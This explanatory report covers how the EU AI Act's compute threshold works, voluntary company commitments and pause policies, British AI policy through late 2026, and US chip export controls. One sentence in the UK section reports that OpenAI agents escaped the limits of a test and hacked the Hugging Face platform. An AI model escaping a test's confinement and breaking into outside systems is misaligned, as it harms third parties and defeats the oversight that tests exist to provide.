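In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, which called instead for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct. Developers would publish standard descriptions of their models and would at first face no sanctions. The French start-up Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha both hoped to compete with the American companies. The paper proposed no compute threshold. The final law imposed binding duties rather than self-regulation, though it lets developers use codes of practice to show that they meet those duties.

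The compute threshold came late in the negotiations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators discussed figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations before settling on 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²¹ would have covered models with a three-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. A prominent paper from July 2023 had already offered 10²⁶ as an example of a simple threshold for dangerous capabilities. (The Grenoble analysis sometimes wrongly gives the unit as FLOP/s.)

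### What happens above 10²⁵ operations

A company planning to train a chatbot model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sell it in the EU would have to follow the rules in Articles 51 and 52. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, reproduces both articles in full.

The company first has to establish that its model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build it into many kinds of product. A chatbot model qualifies, but a model that only forecasts the weather does not, however much compute was used to train it.

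The company then compares its training compute with the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The law classifies models with such capabilities as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Ten thousand H100 chips at 40% utilization would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

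The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. In the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The company does not need the Commission's agreement to start or continue the training run.

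The Commission may also add a model below the threshold to the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, judging by criteria that include its training data, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. In the version of the deal that the Grenoble analysis describes, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counted as having a high impact on the market. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. So a company that kept its training run at 9 × 10²⁴ operations would avoid the presumption but might still have the same duties.

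The Commission can change the figure of 10²⁵ by a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three. Raising or lowering the figure would change only which developers have extra duties.

### The duties that follow

Every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of smaller open-source models are excused from the first two. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

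- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A developer has the same four duties whether it trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations or 10²⁷. Article 55 does not set a higher threshold at which the developer must stop, or any limit on cost.

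The duty to mitigate risks is the most open-ended of the four. It covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, so one could argue that a developer who cannot make a planned model safe must not train it. The wording alone makes it hard to rule out this serious restriction, but it would depend on the dangers of the particular model. A developer could still train a safer model of the same size, while the developer of a small but dangerous model might have to stop if the Commission had designated that model. The duty did not apply in 2023.

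### Counting the operations

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, this total includes computation for everything intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training material that AI models produce, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

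Counting so broadly makes sense because a developer could otherwise move compute from pre-training into later stages and stay under the threshold with an equally capable model. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, found that these later stages were becoming more important. It estimates that one round of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, later stages took about 20% of the total.

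AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind trained in 2017, is a more extreme case. It learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and learning from that move took only about 10¹¹. A count that left out the generation of data would have missed more than 99% of the work. (AlphaGo Zero only plays Go, so it would not be a general-purpose model.)

Erben and colleagues would nevertheless exclude some synthetic data, although the recital makes no such exception. They would count the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model in training, like AlphaGo Zero's moves, but not the compute used to generate datasets that another developer could reuse. Their example is Tülu, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers had several other models answer a set of questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the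 answers. Anyone could train a different model on the same graded answers, so Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to produce them toward Tülu's total.

It is also unclear how far back the counting should go. GPT-4o took a great deal of compute to train. If some of that counted towards every model it graded, a small company could cross the threshold by buying a few thousand grades from OpenAI. Nobody seems to want that result, so a rule that counts everything "intended to enhance" capabilities needs a limit on how far back it applies.

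Merging models causes a similar problem. If a developer trains two models separately and combines their parameters into one, adding up the compute doubles the count, though the merged model is not twice as capable. Erben and colleagues worry that such rules could steer developers away from useful techniques, or towards methods that satisfy the definition but defeat its purpose.

Even with an agreed list of what to include, two honest estimates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared estimates based on hardware with estimates based on parameters and data for 23 models, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ operations by one method could therefore be estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the other. They propose taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which here gives about 9.5 × 10²⁴, just below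 the threshold. They would also let developers skip detailed records for minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute.

These choices could matter for models near the threshold, such as Inflection-2. Inflection AI reported in 2023 using 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, and the presumption applies only above 10²⁵. Had the Act applied, a small amount of fine-tuning could have determined whether the company had to notify the European Commission.

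A more basic objection is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Some newer models also improve their answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question. This happens after deployment, so it isn't counted as training compute.

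These are fair criticisms of the threshold as a way of choosing which models to examine. But if an uncertain compute count puts a model over the threshold, the developer only has to test the model and report on it, and may argue that the classification is wrong.

### Training a large model and never selling it in the EU

The Act would let a company train a model with 10²⁷ operations and keep it in the laboratory. Under Article 2, it covers developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developers are based. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions, and separately excludes models built and used solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release.

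So a model that stays in the laboratory falls outside the duties, whether the company trained it inside or outside the EU. A cap on training compute would have to apply to the training run itself, whereas the Act becomes relevant mainly when someone intends to sell or supply the resulting model.

The Act is less clear about a very large model that a company keeps to itself but uses to write the code for a product that Europeans buy. Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". One could read this as applying the Act to every model above the threshold, even one that never leaves the company. But recitals help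 to interpret a law and cannot create duties by themselves, and Article 2 still refers to placing models on the market. Even on the stricter reading, the company would have to meet the four duties in Article 55 but could still train the model.

The notification rule could require a developer to tell the Commission about a model before it exists, even though Article 2 excludes development activity. The European Commission's help page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* tells providers to notify "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The rule probably means that a developer planning to sell its model in the EU must give early notice. The Act has no waiting period, so the developer can begin training before or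 after it sends the notification.

### The power to take a model off the market

The European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate", according to the Commission's *Article 93*. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover.

Losing access to the EU would seriously harm a company that had spent $100 million on training, and a company that expected this might spend less on its next model. But it would keep the withdrawn model, could go on selling it in other countries, and could train a larger one. Withdrawal restricts what a company may supply to customers in the EU. A car maker that has to recall a model faces a similar restriction, which would not normally be called a limit on its engineering spending.

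Article 93 also lets the Commission request "mitigation measures" when its evaluation of a model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article does not list the possible measures, but the Commission could conceivably ask a provider to pause further training of a model that is already on sale. This is the most likely way the Act could stop a training run, though the Commission would be acting on evidence of danger from a specific model, not on the number of operations used to train it. These powers began to apply only on 2 August 2026.

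### What applied, and when

For general-purpose models, the AI Act took effect in stages.

| Date | What happened | What changed for a developer above 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposed the Act. | Nothing |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators reached a political agreement. | Nothing |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and the Council signed the adopted law. | Nothing |
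| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force. | The law existed, but the duties for models did not yet apply. |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models became applicable. | New models had to comply. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers began. | The Commission could impose fines or seek a withdrawal. |
| 2 August 2027 | The transition for older models ends. | Models marketed before 2 August 2025 must comply. |

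The Act became law in 2024, though sources differ on the date. AGORA dates its enactment to 13 March, when Parliament voted for it, while the regulation is dated 13 June. The Act entered into force on 1 August, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a later amending law.

The EU institutions had not published an official text of the agreement by the end of 2023, so the Grenoble analysis had to rely on a leaked compromise from 7 December. The analysis appeared as a "beta version", with the reminder that "the deal is not done until it's done", because technical talks were due to run until 9 February 2024 and the Council and Parliament still had to vote after that.

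Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023, during the final negotiations. Its estimated training compute was five times the threshold that the negotiators agreed two days later. Under the transitional rule, a model already on the market at that time would have until August 2027 to comply, if it were still on sale (European Commission, 2025).

No EU rule based on training compute bound any developer before 2024. Even if the AI Act had applied in full in December 2023, it would not have capped training compute. Other EU laws did affect AI developers in 2023, and Italy's privacy regulator used one of them against ChatGPT that spring.

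### The guidelines of 2025 and the amendments of 2026

The Commission published guidelines on the duties for general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The guidelines added a second compute figure, which helps to identify who has the basic duties. As a rough test, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

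A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a company would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations modifying it to become the provider under this test, far more than most fine-tuning uses.

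Erben and colleagues recommended raising the systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They thought 10²⁵ would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would overstretch the regulator. They acknowledged an argument for lowering the threshold instead. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models. Which concern matters more depends on whether the EU wants to monitor the few most advanced models or every model above a certain level of ability.

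So far the EU has kept the original figure. Its main revision of the Act, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains no amendment to Articles 51 to 55 or to Article 93. It amends the article on delegated acts and restates there the Commission's power to change the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, from its online edition of the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations.

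The Commission has also taken a fairly gentle approach to enforcement. Its help page describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with fines and withdrawals available if those fail. The Act allows training runs as large as Grok 4's, the largest in Epoch AI's 2026 summary, which used about fifty times as much compute as the threshold.

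## Voluntary commitments and the United Kingdom's choice not to legislate

The United Kingdom did not pass or agree on an AI law in 2023. Its government relied on existing regulators and on promises from the leading companies, much as the White House had done that summer. One of those companies, Anthropic, promised to pause training under certain conditions. None of this was a legal limit, because no outsider could enforce the promises and each company could change its own.

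### Who can enforce a promise

If a law forbids training with more than 10²⁶ operations and a company starts a run of 2 × 10²⁶, a regulator or prosecutor can take the company to court, and a judge can fine it or order it to stop. The company can't opt out, because only the legislature can repeal the law.

If a company had only promised to keep a training run below 10²⁶ operations and then broke that promise, ministers could criticise it, customers might leave and some staff might resign. These consequences can be serious, but no judge could halt the run because of the promise, and the company could withdraw the promise the day before the run began.

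American consumer law is a partial exception. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised a safety promise while secretly breaking it might face a case. The case would concern the deception, not the size of the training run, so a company that openly dropped the promise beforehand would probably not face one.

### The White House commitments

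Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They promised to:

- test their models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks
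- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models against theft
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research harms such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with large problems such as disease and climate change.

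None of these promises limited compute or spending, or required a company to get permission before training a model. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so the White House and the companies evidently expected larger models to follow. Google announced one, Gemini Ultra, in December. The commitments allowed Google to train it but required testing before release.

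The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues took effect, so both sides seem to have seen them as a stopgap.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic went further on 19 September 2023 by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. It would then need stronger safeguards, including enough security that criminals would be unlikely to steal its weights.

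Anthropic promised to test for the next level each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method, since better methods get more out of the same number of operations. Anthropic also promised that if a model reached a level before the safeguards for it were ready, it would pause training until they were.

For example, a model tested at 2 × 10²⁵ effective operations would be due for another test at 8 × 10²⁵. If that test showed level 3 abilities and the security work was unfinished, Anthropic would stop training. If it showed nothing alarming, training could continue to the next test at 3.2 × 10²⁶. Compute determined when Anthropic tested, but training could continue indefinitely if the safeguards were good enough for the abilities the tests found.

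OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, as a beta version on 18 December 2023. The company promised not to further develop any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. OpenAI's leadership would make the decisions, and its board could reverse them.

These policies came closer to a limit than anything the US, UK or EU had put into law by then, because they would forbid further training in some circumstances, whereas Biden's order required only reports. But they had no legal force. Anthropic's board could amend its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management that helps choose the board. This was a stronger internal check than most companies had, but no public authority had to approve a change.

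Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and the third version, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally whenever safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk.

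Whether one finds Anthropic's reasoning persuasive or self-serving, it shows why the difference between a promise and a law matters. A law requiring developers to pause would also have bound Anthropic's American competitors, which would have removed much of the reason for abandoning the promise, and it would have stayed in place until Congress repealed it.

### The March 2023 white paper

British ministers had decided against a new law several months before any of these commitments. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy) presented to Parliament on 29 March, set out five principles for AI:

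- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
- people should be able to find out when a system is in use and how it reaches its decisions
- systems should treat people fairly
- someone should be clearly responsible for each system
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields, without a law requiring them to. The government planned no new AI regulator and no extension of any regulator's remit. It expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, when Parliament had time, but said it would drop the idea if the framework worked well without it.

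In a case study on large language models, the UK government observed that the compute used in training is much easier to assess and govern than data or talent. It suggested monitoring compute, possibly through "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". But it noted that if developers increasingly released their models openly, training compute would be a weaker indicator of who had access to powerful models. The government also asked in its consultation whether measuring compute could be a useful tool for governing such models.

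The British government publicly suggested compulsory reporting based on model size seven months before Biden's order called for it, but did not introduce it. The same case study called specific regulatory action on these models "premature". Adopting the suggestion would have created a reporting requirement, not a cap.

The white paper said that existing regulators might issue "specific guidance and requirements" for developers of language models, but its example was guidance on telling users about AI and its training data, rather than a limit on compute or spending. Regulators would also have had to use powers that Parliament had already given them for other purposes, and the government thought it unlikely that language models would fall squarely within any single regulator's remit.

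### Sunak's speech and the Bletchley summit

By the autumn, ministers were talking much more about extreme risks but had not changed their minds about legislation. On 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed his order, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak (2023) warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity might lose control of it. His answer was "not to rush to regulate", which he called a point of principle. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

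Sunak also said the companies should not be left "marking their own homework". He therefore announced an AI Safety Institute inside government to test new models, building on a £100 million taskforce. In the same speech he promised almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer, which would add computing power, some of it for AI businesses.

The following week he hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which set out a shared view of the risks and a wish to cooperate on them. The declaration was a political statement, not a treaty, and it set no limit on training.

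Companies also made promises around the summit. According to the UK government's response to its white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the technology secretary wrote to seven leading AI companies before the summit to ask them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. The government had also published a guide to good practice. The first of its nine topics was "responsible capability scaling", the approach Anthropic had adopted a few weeks earlier. At the summit, governments and companies agreed that both should help to test the next generation of models before and after release.

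The new institute had no power to compel any of this. Leading companies had pledged to give it priority access to their systems, but the UK government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". Its evaluations would not certify any system as safe, because the available methods might not justify that conclusion. If it found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the rest of government.

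A bad test result from a government institute could still have embarrassed a company into delaying a release. That would be real influence, perhaps more than some regulators have. But the company would have been free to ignore the result, and the arrangement did not depend on how much compute or money went into the model.

### What the government was still considering in February 2024

The government's consultation response, published on 6 February 2024, is good evidence of which powers British law still lacked at the end of 2023. Ministers had good reason to list the powers they had, but they listed questions instead.

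The UK government proposed that any future rules should apply only to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It would identify them by "dynamic thresholds" that combined training compute with tests of capability. It gave no figure like the American 10²⁶ or the European 10²⁵, and it listed whether compute was a useful proxy at all as a question for further study. The duties it was considering for these developers concerned matters such as transparency, risk management and corporate governance.

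The government also wanted to build agreement on "whether there should be conditions" in which pausing the development of specific systems would be right, and its list of questions included at what stage a pause could become necessary. These questions would have made little sense if British law had already capped training runs or required a licence for them.

The response also admitted that regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train the most powerful models. In its hypothetical example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that runs on a foreign company's model. The model has learned from biased hiring records, and the tool unfairly rejects a candidate. The accountancy firm would probably be liable under equality law, but the model's developer might face no claim. If the law had difficulty holding that developer responsible for a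 biased product, it was poorly suited to controlling the size of the developer's training runs.

### The argument over whether promises were enough

The UK government expected every country to need binding rules eventually. It conceded that companies were competing intensely to release more capable models, and that their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. It still favoured waiting, arguing that early rules could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly and discourage useful innovation, while voluntary measures would let officials learn what worked.

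Under the UK government's own test, ministers would legislate only if they concluded that existing safeguards and legal powers were inadequate and that they could not rely on all the relevant companies to carry out voluntary measures. They would also need to be confident that a law could significantly reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation or competition.

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The MPs considered this a breach of the voluntary agreement made at Bletchley. They proposed that the next government name the developers publicly, according to a statement carried by Wired-Gov. They also wanted ministers to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed.

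Naming a company can embarrass it but does not give the institute access to its model. The episode supports the critics, at least on access. It is less directly relevant to training compute, since neither the companies nor the government had promised to limit it.

The government's approach was still drawing criticism in June 2026, when a speaker in a House of Lords debate said the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, had called it "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

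Kanishka Narayan (2026) defended the emphasis on expertise in a different way in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as the minister for AI. He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills during the Industrial Revolution, but that they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which had four inspectors at first. The comparison is a fair argument for building up an institute that understands AI, but a weaker one for leaving that institute without legal powers, since the factory inspectors had a law to enforce.

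### British policy since 2024

The Labour Party, which took office in July 2024, had intended to legislate. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* quotes Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, as saying Labour would put the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing". The bill had not appeared by March 2025, when Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, warned that ministers might be delaying it to align themselves with the Trump administration (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*).

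Kyle announced in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and concentrate on serious emerging risks such as chemical and biological weapons. The renaming did not give the institute any power over developers.

Pressure for a law grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In a letter to Narayan on 4 September, Onwurah asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked for a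 ban on superintelligence, which the government rejected as the wrong approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

Narayan's tone in October was firmer than Sunak's had been. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) accepted that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. In his speech the same day, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

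So far this has meant amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and would bring data centres under its security rules. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment of 19 October would help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the clause would be a large change from voluntary access, but it would still not cap training. The bill had not passed by the end of November.

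*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework" for the safety of the most advanced AI. The gaps it identified include insufficient controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release, no power to halt deployment, and no legal right of access to models, so the institute still depended on companies' cooperation.

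Prime Minister Andy Burnham, appearing before a committee of senior MPs on 30 November, quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute thought it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go.

Burnham called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what he wants it to secure:

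- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A future agreement could use a compute limit to help keep humans in control, but Burnham did not propose one.

He is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he acknowledged that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, and that the government has set no timetable for the bill. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government had again stressed the role of existing regulators.

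A few days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC more bluntly that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and that a British one could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The first claim is an overstatement, since the EU has passed such a law for 27 countries and applies it to foreign developers that sell there. His worry about access is more plausible. Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted, and they could decide that the British market is too small to justify complying with separate rules.

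## Export controls limited chips sent abroad, not training at home

Britain relied on promises, but by the time of Sunak's speech the United States had been restricting exports of the fastest AI chips for a year. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that later sent out the survey under Biden's order, wrote these rules. They were the only binding American rules before 2024 meant to restrict access to computing power for AI. Wilfully breaking the export regulations can bring up to twenty years in prison, compared with one year for ignoring a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act.

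The rules covered selling, shipping or passing on chips and computers outside the United States. A Californian developer who bought the same chips for a data centre in Texas did not need a licence.

### The chip test of October 2022

BIS (2022) released its first rule on 7 October 2022, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip had both of these properties:

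- a processing performance of 4,800 or more
- the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory.

Processing performance is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992, or 4% above the threshold. It could also exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both tests.

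Multiplying by the number of bits adjusts for the fact that a chip's speed depends on the size of the numbers it processes. The A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, at 624 trillion operations a second, but 624 × 8 is again 4,992. Biden's order, a year later, did not include this adjustment in its threshold for clusters.

The interconnect test, which covers how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Developers split the work among thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow links leave the chips idle more of the time. The October 2022 test therefore targeted chips that had both fast processing and fast links.

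BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expected to refuse them. The requirement also covered computers that contained such a chip, and chips made abroad with certain American technology or software. The rule would have had little effect without that last provision, because a company in Taiwan makes Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Both tests measured speed, so neither limited how long anyone could run a chip. A company in Shanghai that had bought a thousand A100s in 2021 could keep training with them. Suppliers could generally repair those chips and update their software without a new licence if the original export had been lawful.

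### The supercomputer rule

The same rule restricted supplies for supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical top speed of at least 100 double-precision (64-bit) petaflops or 200 single-precision (32-bit) petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. BIS explained the volume as 6,400 square feet of floor filled with racks 6.5 feet high.

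The A100 performs up to 19.5 trillion double-precision operations a second, so about 5,100 of them would make a supercomputer under the export rules. Epoch AI lists nearly five times as many A100s for GPT-4. On 16-bit numbers, 5,100 A100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, less than 2% of the speed at which Biden's order required Americans to report a cluster. Exporters could therefore need a licence to send parts for a machine in China that would be much too small to require reporting in the United States.

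An exporter needed a licence for a wide range of chips and computer equipment if it knew that someone would use them to build, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China. One company complained that this could prohibit shipping a standard laptop. Another pointed out that a customer could start with a machine below the supercomputer threshold and quietly add parts later. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that its definition was clear, and that exporters should judge by the information they received in the normal course of business. BIS also confirmed that computers linked through the internet over long distances did not count as one supercomputer.

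The supercomputer definition resembles a cap on training more than the chip test does because it covers a whole machine, but its threshold is also a speed. A cluster of A100s just below the threshold, at 40% utilization, could perform GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a little over a year, and its owner could then keep running it. Above the threshold, the rule restricted what suppliers could provide for the machine but did not limit how many calculations its operator could run.

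BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that American suppliers generally need a licence to deal with. The 28 included seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. The change extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made products. This came close to regulating particular AI developers, though the licence requirement still applied to their suppliers.

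### The A800 and the revision of October 2023

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing chips with slower links. Its A800 computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second with other chips. This put it below one of the rule's two thresholds, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. Nvidia later made a similar version of the H100 for China, called the H800.

| Chip | Processing performance | Data exchanged with other chips | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
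|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 gigabytes a second | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 gigabytes a second | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 gigabytes a second | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 gigabytes a second | No | Yes |

Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, even though its processing performance was more than three times the threshold, because its interconnect was slow enough to fall outside the controls. The slower links hindered large training runs but did not prevent them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times GPT-3's total.

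BIS announced a revised rule on 17 October 2023 that dropped the interconnect test. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this test. A processing performance of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. Officials said the new rule would cover the A800 and H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily.

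BIS expected buyers to try other ways around the controls, such as buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. It therefore added a test of performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a processing performance of at least 1,600 now came under the strict controls if its density was at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a performance of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres would have a density of 6.7, so exporting it to China would require a licence, even though it would take two and a half such chips to match one A100.

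Exporting some chips slightly below these thresholds also required a licence or advance notice to BIS. The revised rule covered some high-end gaming chips too, as CSET notes, but Americans could still buy those in shops.

The revision took effect on 17 November 2023. It extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with a presumption of approval for most of those that, unlike China, were not under an American arms embargo. Exporters also needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips were going.

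### Whom the rules bound

The export rules meet two of the four conditions for a legal limit on training, because they were binding law and applied before 1 January 2024. They fail the other two because they did not restrict domestic training and did not cap the compute or money used for training.

US export rules restricted British and European companies' resale of chips but did not limit their AI development. In December 2023, a London company that owned a thousand A100s could train on them for as long as it liked, and buy ten thousand more if Nvidia would sell them. It needed an American licence to sell its old chips to a buyer in Beijing, because the export regulations continue to apply to such chips after they leave the United States. A Chinese buyer also needed a licence to pass the chips on to another company in China.

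American export controls did restrict Chinese-owned companies in Europe. From November 2023, a London laboratory with a parent company in Beijing could not import A100s unless its supplier had an American licence. This restriction on a UK developer was real and potentially severe, but it came from American law, depended on who owned the laboratory, and would have applied even to the purchase of a single chip. The laboratory could still use any chips it already had for a training run of any size.

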